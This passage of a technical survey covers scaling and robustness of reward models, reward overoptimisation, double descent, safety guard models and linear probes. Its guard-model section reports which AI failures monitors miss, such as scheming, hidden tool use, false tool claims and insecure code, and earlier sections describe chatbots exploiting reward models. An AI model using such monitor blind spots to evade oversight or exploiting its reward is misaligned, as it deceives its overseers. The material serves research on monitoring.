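Their reward models learned to predict preferences for longer answers before preferences for shorter ones. On held-out pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, accuracy reached 82% early in training and stayed there. On pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer, accuracy started at 57% and rose slowly with more data. These pairs resemble the waterbirds pictured on land backgrounds in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, except that the reward models never saw a pair twice, so they had little opportunity to memorise the exceptions.

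At about 12.6 million comparisons, the largest model's training loss suddenly dropped. Every comparison was new, so the drop was an improvement on unseen pairs. It was not a second descent, because the loss had been falling steadily before it.

Performance also depended on the source of the training data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 comparisons from a single source scored 69.0% on RewardBench with Quora data, 77.0% with Reddit data and 84.4% with StackExchange data. Training only on StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83.3%, although most of the benchmark is unrelated to mathematics.

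Wang, Lin and colleagues also trained reward models directly on smaller sets of human preferences. The next table compares two sizes after training on the same 7,000 or so comparisons from HelpSteer2, without the StackExchange stage:

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6% | 70.2% |
| Well-written but wrong responses (OffsetBias) | 78.9% | 83.1% |
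| Votes on Chatbot Arena | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| Correct code (MBPP-Plus) | 72.2% | 70.5% |
| Safety (RewardBench) | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 72.7% | 69.4% |

The two safety tests gave opposite results. On RMB's harmlessness test, the larger model also did worse after training on two other preference sets, and it did worse after training on any of the three when the StackExchange stage came first. The study doesn't explain why. The test's labels come mainly from GPT-4, and a larger model may match the training annotators' harm judgments more closely where they differ from GPT-4's. A developer can't assume that a larger reward model will judge safety better because it judges facts better.

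### Images, video and individual preferences

Results for images and video are more favourable to large reward models. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, built reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters from models that process both images and text. Each one is asked whether a generated image is better than a reference image, and the reward is the probability it gives to answering "yes". Larger reward models led to better images and videos, and their scores still varied widely late in training. Wu and colleagues take this variation as a sign that the generator had not collapsed into producing a few high-scoring images.

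Varied scores show that the outputs are diverse, but a generator could also produce diverse outputs by exploiting a reward model in many different ways, so the improvement in quality is better evidence. Size was not the only cause of the variety, since changing from an ordinary numerical score to the yes-or-no format already increased it at 2 billion parameters. The models all come from the InternVL family, but they may differ in pretraining as well as size.

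A large lead on familiar data can disappear on new data. For Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, annotators labelled 250,000 videos for training and another 50,000 from other video generators for testing. Each annotator marked a single video as a pass or a fail, because five annotators agreed 77% of the time on this task and only 55% when comparing two videos. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting reward model and of the best of seven earlier ones:

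| Quality judged | Videos | New reward model | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic physics and bodies | familiar generators | 78.5% | 67.4% |
| Realistic physics and bodies | new generators | 80.1% | 71.6% |
| Match with the prompt | familiar generators | 79.0% | 54.9% |
| Match with the prompt | new generators | 60.3% | 60.5% |

The new model kept most of its lead on realism but lost its entire 24-point lead on matching the prompt. The earlier models were trained on other data, so some of the new model's lead on familiar generators probably came from training on data similar to the test set rather than from a better method.

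Users also differ in what they want from the same chatbot. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses in clearly different styles to each of 1,097 tasks, then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and another asks for an explanation for a teenagers' workshop. Each response is the right choice for one of the prompts, so a reward model that ignored the requested style and always ranked the four in the same order would get 50% of pairs right and pick the best response 25% of the time.

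The best of 24 reward models got 70.0% of pairs right. No model picked the best response more than 49.3% of the time, and this measure matters more when a developer uses a reward model to choose one response from many. The model with the highest pairwise accuracy had 8 billion parameters, although the test included models with up to 685 billion. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the 685-billion-parameter model is a general language model that Zhou and Li prompted to act as a judge, while the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on millions of comparisons.

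Two reward models in the test, both built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, show the effect of data more clearly. The first Skywork reward model learned from about 80,000 comparisons, and its successor from 26 million. Pairwise accuracy rose from 64.7% to 68.0%. The newer data was also selected more carefully, so quantity may not explain even this small gain.

### Penalties for steadier scores

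Several groups have changed the training loss to make reward models more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace the problem to the network's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the final layer calculates the score. The score is a product of three quantities:

score = length of final weights × length of hidden state × cosine of the angle between them

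The Bradley–Terry loss always falls when the preferred response's score rises further above the rejected one's. In their experiments, the length of the final layer's weight vector stayed close to 1, so the network widened this gap through its hidden states, whose lengths became increasingly uneven. They believe this unevenness makes scores unreliable on new inputs.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss for each batch of comparisons:

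loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (average score in the batch)²

They trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 comparisons between responses from 17 chatbots. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the comparisons. They then tested the models on familiar prompts and chatbots, on new prompts, on responses from four new chatbots, and on both changes at once. The penalty improved on the plain loss in all four cases. With a separate, higher-quality training set, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by more than 5% on the harder tasks in RM-Bench. A chatbot trained against that model wrote responses 40% shorter and won 7% more often on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that compares chatbots' responses.

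The penalty allows extreme scores, since 50 and −50 average to zero. The Bradley–Terry loss ignores a constant added to every score, so a network could in principle satisfy the penalty just by subtracting a constant. Hong and colleagues still measured more even hidden states, but other training setups may not reproduce the effect. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tried a similar penalty that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero, but left it out of the final recipe.

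*reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models on inputs reworded or otherwise altered in ways that should not change the ranking. Its training method adds a penalty when a response and its paraphrase get different scores. The resulting model lost less accuracy under the alterations, including kinds very different from paraphrasing. The safety questions were an exception, probably because the training data, HelpSteer2, contains no explicit safety examples.

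To limit exploitation under optimisation, Lian and colleagues add pairs of videos that both passed and give each pair a target probability of 0.5, like the ties in Cohere's soft labels. This penalises a large score gap between two good videos, which leaves fewer unusually high scores for a video generator to exploit.

### Optimising against a fixed reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of what happens when a language model is optimised against a reward model. Human judgements at every step would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.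 They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against each smaller model, using the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

They used two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far either method moves the distribution of responses from the original. For best-of-n it has a formula:

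KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With 1,000 responses it is about 5.9, and with 60,000 about 10. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the change in true quality:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the score becomes misleading. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its value is α²/(4β), and falls back to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

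Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. True quality peaks at a gain of 1.25 when n is about 1,400. If a better reward model halves β, the peak gain doubles to 2.5, but reaching it would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. In practice, a developer using that reward model would see only the rising part of the curve.

Larger reward models had a smaller β and a higher peak in true quality. With reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, so almost all the benefit of larger models came from a later and slower decline in true quality. More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Below that number, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

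Training for four epochs instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while one epoch on four times as much data improved it substantially. The gold model's labels contained no random errors, so this experiment does not test the effect of memorising such errors, which may have caused Cohere's collapse on a second epoch.

Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true quality at almost the same KL divergence. Developers often penalise this divergence to keep a chatbot close to its starting point. Adding the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

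Their formula suggests that pausing to collect new labels would be a more effective remedy. If the developer trains a new reward model at k evenly spaced points, and α and β stay the same each time, the final gain rises by βd log k. They did not test this prediction in their experiments. The gold model also can't reproduce the mistakes people make about what they want, such as preferring a response that only looks correct.

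### The value of more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The proof assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. A set of M comparisons mentions at most 2M responses and gives no information about the rest. A developer can therefore do no better, on average, than to pick the best of the mentioned responses that suit the prompt. The best of m draws lies at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The average reward can also rise by at most σ√(2K), because K limits how much the distribution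 of responses can change.

If K is large enough not to be the limit, multiplying the data by ten has a small effect:

| Comparisons | log M | √(log M) | Gain relative to 30,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.0 | 2.83 | 0.88 |
| 30,000 | 10.3 | 3.21 | 1.00 |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 3.55 | 1.11 |
| 3,000,000 | 14.9 | 3.86 | 1.20 |

Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by about 11%. Doubling the gain would take 30,000⁴ comparisons, or nearly a billion billion. The law also implies that the strength of optimisation, K, should grow in step with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify choosing among about ten times as many responses. If K is smaller than log M, K limits the gain, and more data would not raise it.

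To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for one epoch on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They plotted the highest true quality that each reward model reached with best-of-n sampling. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The tests favoured √(log M) over log M only for the larger reward models.

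The law describes the best case, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find the best n for each reward model. A developer without a gold model could only estimate it. Their fitted curves also include a constant, so the percentage gained from more data differs from the table. They did not use human labels or train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, although an idealised version of reinforcement learning gave similar results.

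The experiment is also a partial test for sample-wise double descent. As the dataset grew, the smallest reward model went from a million parameters per comparison to 2,000. In one version, random noise reversed about a third of the labels. True quality still rose roughly in line with the law, with no sign that more data made it much worse at any point. Because the models trained for only one epoch, they may never have reached the interpolation threshold.

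### Validation loss and ensembles

Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever the mix of model size and data, but they found only weak evidence for this. If they are right, a developer could use held-out data to choose the safest reward model.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found a counterexample among five reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on the same data without label noise and differing only in random seed. The model with the highest validation loss was not overoptimised, while others with lower loss were. Both findings can be right, because Gao and colleagues mostly compared averages over several seeds. Validation loss may reflect the benefits of size and data but not differences in vulnerability between nearly identical models.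 Five models are also too few to rule out a weak relationship between loss and overoptimisation.

The differences between seeds can be useful. Coste and colleagues combined the scores of all five models in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose all five models give one response a score of 2, while a second response gets 6 from one model and 1.5 from each of the others. The first response scores 2 under all three methods. The second has an average of 2.4, but its lowest score is 1.5, and subtracting half the variance reduces its average to about 0.8, so it ranks above the first only when the scores are averaged.

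Compared with single reward models, the ensembles raised final true quality under best-of-n sampling by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, averaging alone allowed overoptimisation, but the two cautious methods prevented it. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small penalty on the KL divergence to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, and the larger penalty noticeably lowered quality.

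Larger reward models and more data added to the gains from ensembles. Four or five members were enough, and each was fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, which takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one.

An ensemble can't correct errors that all its members share, such as a preference for length. In one example, the researchers asked for the airport nearest to Seattle. The chatbot trained against a single reward model named the airport, then said several times that it was a major hub for airlines. The three chatbots trained against ensembles were less repetitive, but all of them still added details that no one had asked for. In later work cited by Aouad and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation but don't eliminate it.

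### Why overoptimisation is not the double descent peak

In both overoptimisation and double descent, a measure of quality improves and then gets worse, but the two curves describe different experiments. A double descent curve compares reward models of different sizes, or at different stages of training, on inputs from one fixed source. An overoptimisation curve keeps the reward model fixed and changes the inputs. Its turning point depends on how far the chatbot has moved from the training responses, not on how many labels the reward model can fit. In the formulas of Gao and colleagues, true quality keeps falling after its maximum as d grows, with no second improvement.

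Label noise is not necessary for overoptimisation, since Gao and colleagues observed it with labels that always matched the gold model. Random errors in the scores are not sufficient for it either, at least in a simple case. Suppose a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. On average, choosing responses with higher scores then raises the true reward by

gain in score × variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

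If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, three quarters of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. Noise of this kind makes optimisation less efficient but never lowers quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses outside the training distribution, where features such as length no longer correlate with quality.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reach the same conclusion from theory. They prove that even with unlimited comparisons from the original chatbot, a reward model can be inaccurate on responses from the chatbot that training produces. More data doesn't remove this error, but it does remove the double descent peak. Their argument combines the change in responses (covariate shift) with the assumption that the reward model can't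 represent people's preferences exactly, so fitting it favours accuracy on common responses over rare ones. A very large network may come closer to an exact fit, but it still has to extrapolate to responses that the original chatbot almost never wrote.

One way to correct for the shift in the chatbot's responses during training is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. Each pair's weight is the probability that the current chatbot would write both responses, divided by the probability that the original one would. If training has made each response three times as likely, the pair counts nine times as much. This method needs no new labels, and it produced better chatbots than standard methods did on summaries and general instructions. But its guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest weight, so the method becomes less reliable as the chatbot moves further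 from the original.

Although the two problems are different, noisy and scarce labels can contribute to both. The earlier example of benign overfitting in linear regression shows how. It has 1,000 examples, a noise variance of 0.25 and 100,000 weak directions with a variance of 0.0001 each. The model stores nearly all of the noise as weights on the weak directions. These weights have a squared size of about

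examples × noise variance / total variance of weak directions = 1,000 × 0.25/10 = 25

so taken together they have a length of 5. New inputs vary so little along them that they add only 0.0025 to the held-out error. An optimiser, however, can choose its direction. Changing an input by a distance of 1 along these weights raises the score by 5 and true quality by nothing. If the signal strength is 1, the same distance in the best real direction raises true quality by only 1.

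If the model instead has a million weak directions with the same total variance, the held-out error from noise falls by a factor of ten, as it does in a second descent. The weights still have a length of 5, so the larger model is just as easy to exploit even though it is more accurate on held-out data.

Unlike the optimiser in this linear example, a chatbot has to write text, so it can't move in an arbitrary direction, and a reward model trained for one epoch memorises much less noise than the linear model does. The example still shows that a second descent in held-out error does not imply any protection against optimisation. To compare how well reward models of different sizes withstand optimisation, a developer would have to optimise a chatbot against each one and collect new human judgements of the responses.

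## Guard models on unfamiliar harms

Safety classifiers also receive inputs unlike their training data. People find new ways to misuse chatbots, operators write new policies, and chatbots that once only answered questions now use software tools and produce long logs of their actions.

Published guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar harms because their developers have usually trained them on a vast range of harms. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guard models on restricted data.

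### Leaving whole kinds of harm out of training

The MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark has 85,164 labelled training conversations, with prompts from HH-RLHF. One language model wrote responses with a specified level of harmful intent, and another scored the harm in each response to label it safe or unsafe. The labels may therefore contain the scoring model's systematic errors, as in weak-to-strong training.

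The training data leave out seven kinds of failure, which the researchers use only for testing:

- jailbreaks, where a disguised request gets a harmful answer
- false claims that a tool worked, or that a missing tool exists
- tool use that the chatbot hides from the user
- code with security holes
- scheming, where the chatbot's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful plan
- extreme flattery
- advice meant to control the user

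A language model then searched samples of the training conversations for each kind of failure. It reported matches in under 3% of the sampled conversations for six kinds and in 7.8% for controlling advice. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes. The underlying language models' pretraining data probably included descriptions of all seven kinds, but Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour counts as harmful mainly from later training.

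Every monitor gives each conversation a score. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations are flagged, then measure recall, the share of harmful conversations above the threshold. They trained guard models of three sizes from each of two families, with the same data and settings throughout:

| Base model | Recall, familiar harms | Recall, seven unfamiliar kinds | The same, with two added detectors |
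|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 21.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 87.8% | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 88.6% | 28.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 86.6% | 21.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 90.8% | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 92.6% | 32.9% | 33.3% |

The last two columns average only the seven unfamiliar kinds of harm. Feng and colleagues report higher averages, such as 38.8% for the 9-billion-parameter guard and 45.7% with both detectors, because they also count the familiar harms as an eighth test set.

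Larger guard models did better on both familiar and unfamiliar harms, but the improvement was proportionally smaller on unfamiliar ones. The largest Gemma guard missed 45% fewer familiar harms than the smallest, and 15% fewer unfamiliar harms. For Qwen, the figures were 29% and 9%.

Larger guards do better on average, but the averages also hide differences between kinds of harm. Recall on scheming rose from 14% to 42% as the Gemma guards grew, but fell from 36% to 25% between the smallest and largest Qwen guards. No guard model caught insecure code.

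### Detecting the unfamiliar

The two added detectors measure how unusual a conversation is. One is a language model trained on the safe conversations, which gives a high score to text it predicts poorly (high perplexity). The other uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a new conversation's final-layer activations in the guard model lie from those of safe training conversations. A weighted sum combines these scores with the guard's own. Feng and colleagues chose the largest weight that did not lower recall on familiar harms, so they needed no examples of unfamiliar ones.

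These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma guard:

| Unfamiliar failure | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 89.7% |

Adding only the perplexity detector gave an average of 36.3%, and adding only the distance detector gave 38.1%. Taking the highest score from five guard models gave 29.5%, slightly less than using one guard. Ensembles had helped Coste and colleagues' reward models, but these five guards gave nearly identical scores. A language model with no safety training, prompted to rate conversations against written principles, caught only 13.6%.

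With both detectors, the smallest Qwen guard did slightly better than a guard 20 times its size without them. The detectors barely improved the largest Gemma guard. Feng and colleagues suspect that this model needed different training settings from the smaller ones.

The detectors also flag unusual but harmless conversations. With both detectors, the 9-billion-parameter monitor flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard alone flagged none. When the researchers used only the distance detector, adding 20 Swahili conversations to its data reduced false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%. A developer has to find such a mistake before correcting it this way.

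More varied training data helped with some harms. For each kind of failure, the researchers trained one guard on the other six kinds together. They compared it with six guards that had each learned one extra kind, counting a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. Recall on scheming was 82% for the single guard and 58% for the six, so training on the kinds together gave the guard something that training on them separately did not. On jailbreaks the single guard did worse, at 61% against 69%. The comparison favours the six guards somewhat, because each can raise its own false alarms.

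### New formats and policies

A familiar harm can also appear in an unfamiliar format. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 cases from public safety data and presented them as prompts, responses, conversations, logs of an AI agent using tools, and logs of several agents working together. It then trained existing Qwen3Guard models for two epochs on the resulting set of about 8,500 examples.

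The training objective adds two terms to the usual classification loss. A contrastive term trains the network to represent versions of the same case similarly and to separate them from other cases. A calibration term penalises confidence that doesn't match how reliably the model labels other versions of the case.

They used three tests. ATBench contains agent logs in a layout that the training data lack. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench supply a policy with each example, and the guard has to decide whether the behaviour breaks it. The scores are F1, out of 100:

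| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Original Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| 0.6 billion, new data, classification loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| UniGuard, 0.6 billion | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| UniGuard, 4 billion | 67.1 | 65.8 | 74.7 |
| UniGuard, 8 billion | 66.8 | 65.8 | 75.0 |

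For the smallest model, the new data raised the average score by 32 points, and the two extra loss terms added another 13. Making the model 13 times larger added half a point. Pham, Vu and colleagues conclude that generalising to new formats depends more on the structure of the training signal than on model size.

The formats were not entirely new, because the training data included agent logs in other layouts. Removing the single-agent logs from training lowered the ATBench score to 62.4. The researchers also make no claim about new kinds of harm, so their result doesn't conflict with the modest benefit of size in MOOD.

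The calibration term mattered when the guard could pass uncertain cases to a person. The researchers set a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of familiar cases itself. On the three tests, it then decided 73% to 78% of cases with the term and 34% to 42% without it.

The choice of policy can affect the original Qwen3Guard models' scores more than model size does. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the three sizes have average F1 scores of 88.1, 89.3 and 90.0 on English prompts in familiar formats, a range of about 2 points. On one of those benchmarks, Aegis, the largest model scores 91.4 if "controversial" prompts count as harmful and 76.0 if they count as safe, a difference of about 15 points.

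### Comparing published guard models

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on over 100,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless, from eight domains including finance, law and cybersecurity. They generated the examples from more than 150 published policies.

Newer versions of Meta's Llama Guard covered more risks. Across 23 categories based on Instagram's rules, average F1 rose from 0.29 for the first version to 0.61 for the fourth, and the score for misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69. But the score for hate speech, a much more common concern, fell from 0.78 in the third version to 0.73 in the fourth.

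In two model families, a smaller model beat a larger one. Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 0.49 with 1 billion parameters and 0.42 with 8 billion. IBM's Granite Guardian scored 0.77 with 3 billion and 0.75 with 5 billion.

The Llama Guard result is poor evidence in favour of small models, because the smaller model was close to guessing. Its F1 and recall imply that, in every domain, only 48% to 50% of the items it flagged were harmful, about the same share as in the data. Flagging half of all items at random would give an F1 of 0.5, higher than the 0.4 for a guard that raised no false alarms but caught a quarter of the harmful items. On messaging platforms, about 80% of the items that the 8-billion-parameter model flagged were harmful, although it too was near chance in some domains, such as finance. Holding the false-alarm rate constant, as Feng and colleagues did, makes models of different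 sizes easier to compare.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, also found that smaller models outperformed larger ones in two guard families, and that all ten models tested were less accurate on unpublished prompts than on published ones. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a 0.3-billion-parameter guard that scored within 1.4 F1 points of the best model in its comparison, and attributes such results to data quality, training strategy and specialisation.

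None of these comparisons traces a double descent curve. Published guards of different sizes usually also differ in training data, base model and training method, and any of these differences could cause a dip or rise between two of them. The fourth Llama Guard, for example, is both larger and newer than the first.

MOOD and UniGuard control for most of these differences, but each tests only three sizes per family, uses one training length, and does not deliberately vary label noise. A peak could lie between two sizes or outside the tested range. As with reward models, steady improvement with size does not show which side of the interpolation threshold a guard is on.

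### How often safety annotators disagree

A controlled experiment would need realistic levels of label noise. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) measured how much annotators disagreed on prompts that a group of classifiers rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the annotators called about half of the prompts harmful, they gave the same label to about 78% of all the prompts. By the same calculation as for reward models, 13% to 23% of labels would then differ from what most annotators would choose.

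The new labels matched the original ones in WildGuardMix, a widely used safety data set, on only 72% of prompts. The relabelled prompts were unusually hard, so disagreement across the whole data set is probably lower.

Other developers have checked safety labels with models or against their own rules:

- For *Protect* (2025), a teacher model changed about 21% of the original labels in a guard's training data, mostly by clearing items that had been marked as violations.
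- The developers of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) examined items that public benchmarks label harmful and their guard had passed. They judged 77% of these labels to be wrong, though they were applying their own policy to their own model's apparent mistakes.

Such disagreements have several causes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives examples from language models that labelled the same responses. Some made mistakes, such as marking down a safe response because its prompt was unsafe. Others had to apply an unclear policy, or differed over what is acceptable. Only the mistakes are likely to resemble the random wrong labels in most double descent experiments. An unclear policy produces errors that cluster in particular kinds of content.

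### A controlled sweep

A sweep for safety classifiers could follow the design proposed earlier for reward models, with whole categories of harm held out. It would start from ordinary pretrained language models, because a published guard has already learned about most harms. The researchers would need about 10,000 training examples and would vary four things:

| Axis | Settings |
|---|---|
| Size | five models from one family |
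| Label noise | 0%, 10% or 20% of labels reversed at random, or 10% concentrated in a few categories |
| Epochs | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 |
| Held-out harms | three of 15 categories at a time, in five rotations |

The categories could start from the 15 domains of harm in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), which merged and relabelled examples from nine safety data sets. Labels were accepted when three language models agreed, and disputed conversations went to annotators. For the sweep, several people would need to label the test examples, since models that agree can share a mistake.

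With 12 equal-sized categories left for training, reversing 40% of the labels in three of them would make 10% of all labels wrong. Comparing this with 10% random label noise would show whether clustered errors do more harm. As in the reward-model design, the reversed labels would also be used to locate the interpolation threshold.

The researchers would also vary only how much of a single model they train, from a rank-one adapter to all of its weights, to separate the effect of better pretrained features from that of capacity. If recall on held-out harms improved with the size of the base model but not with the number of trained weights, better pretrained features would be the likelier cause.

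The researchers would have to keep the ratio of safe to harmful examples fixed, because the Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples made a classifier more permissive. They would tune the learning rate for each size, use that rate at every noise level, and disable early stopping. For each number of epochs, they would measure recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, separately for familiar and held-out harms, and count false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text. With 2,000 harmful test examples in a category, a recall of 40% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a moderate peak.

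Three random seeds for every combination would take 300 training runs, each measured at seven points. Together, the runs would process 192 million training examples, equivalent to about 160 passes through Qwen3Guard's data. A first stage with two noise levels, one rotation and one seed would need ten runs.

A second descent would support using larger or longer-trained guards only if recall on the held-out harms also recovered. That recall would also have to be higher than that of a small, briefly trained guard combined with detectors for unusual inputs.

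## Probes with more features than examples

Among reward models and safety classifiers, linear probes are the closest to the models that theorists can solve. A linear probe has one weight for each input activation, plus a constant. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a probe on a single layer has 4,096 weights. Developers often train such probes on a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

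### How many labels a linear probe can fit

A linear probe can fit its training labels perfectly if a flat boundary in activation space puts every example on the correct side. When there are no more examples than activation dimensions, such a boundary almost always exists, whatever the labels. A probe with 4,096 weights and 1,000 training examples can therefore get every label right even if the labels are random.

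In the 1960s Thomas Cover worked out how far this ability extends. For n examples in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can produce is

2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are 2ⁿ possible labellings, and the boundary can produce exactly half of them when n = 2d. For 4,096 activations, the interpolation threshold for random labels is therefore at 8,192 examples. The change is abrupt. The probe can fit about 98% of random labellings of 8,000 examples, but only about 1% for 8,400.

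Real labels depend on the activations, which makes them easier to fit. Candès and Sur derived the threshold for such labels, and for unequal classes, in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (2018). The table applies their formula to 4,096 activations. In the last three rows, the labels follow a linear rule, except that some are randomly flipped.

| Labels | Examples at the threshold |
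|---|---|
| Random, half in each class | 8,192 |
| Random, 90% in one class | 16,100 |
| Linear rule, 20% reversed | 9,800 |
| Linear rule, 10% reversed | 12,300 |
| Linear rule, 5% reversed | 15,600 |

Some developers fit probes by least squares, treating the two labels as the numbers 1 and −1. An exact fit then has to reproduce these numbers, which is harder than putting each example on the correct side of the boundary. *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* (Kini and Thrampoulidis, 2020) shows that the least-squares threshold is at one example per feature, here 4,096, whatever the labels.

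### The error curve for linear classification

Most probes minimise the logistic loss, which reward models also use but apply to the gap between two scores. If no boundary separates the two classes of training examples, one set of weights gives the lowest loss. If a boundary separates them, larger weights always lower the loss further, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction settles on that of the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples.

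Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, calculated the test error on both sides of the threshold. They varied the number of features the classifier used, with the unused ones acting as noise. As features were added, the error fell and then rose below the threshold, and fell again just after it. The lowest error came after the threshold when all features were equally informative, but could come before it when the first few features carried most of the signal. For one model size, tripling the number of examples raised the error.

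The least-squares curve is easier to calculate. The next table adapts Kini and Thrampoulidis's formula to 4,096 isotropic activations and a linear rule with 10% of training labels reversed. It shows how often the least-squares probe disagrees with the rule on new examples. The last column is for a class-mean probe, whose weights are the average activations of one class minus those of the other.

| Training examples | Error, least squares | Error, class means |
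|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 38% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 39% | 34% |
| 4,000 | 46% | 32% |
| 5,000 | 38% | 30% |
| 8,192 | 28% | 27% |
| 16,384 | 19% | 21% |
| 40,960 | 12% | 15% |

When the classes are balanced, a penalised probe's direction approaches the class-mean direction as the penalty on large weights grows. The two columns therefore show the extremes of no penalty and a very strong one. The class-mean probe's error has no peak, but with plenty of data it is higher than the unpenalised probe's.

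Kini and Thrampoulidis found that error changes less with model size under logistic loss than under least squares, although least squares sometimes reaches a lower error.

### Why real probes may show no peak

Real probes do far better than the table predicts. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found that on several public safety data sets, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model was already near its best with 32 labels, which would be almost useless if the activations were isotropic.

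Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a probe learns quickly if the label depends on the high-variance directions. Candès and Sur prove that the threshold doesn't depend on how the variance is spread, as long as every direction has some. But fitting arbitrary labels through the low-variance directions takes very large weights, which the usual penalty discourages.

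Common software sets this penalty through a number C, with a smaller C meaning a stronger penalty. With n examples, a direction with variance v keeps at most roughly this share of the weight it would have without a penalty:

v / (v + 4/(nC))

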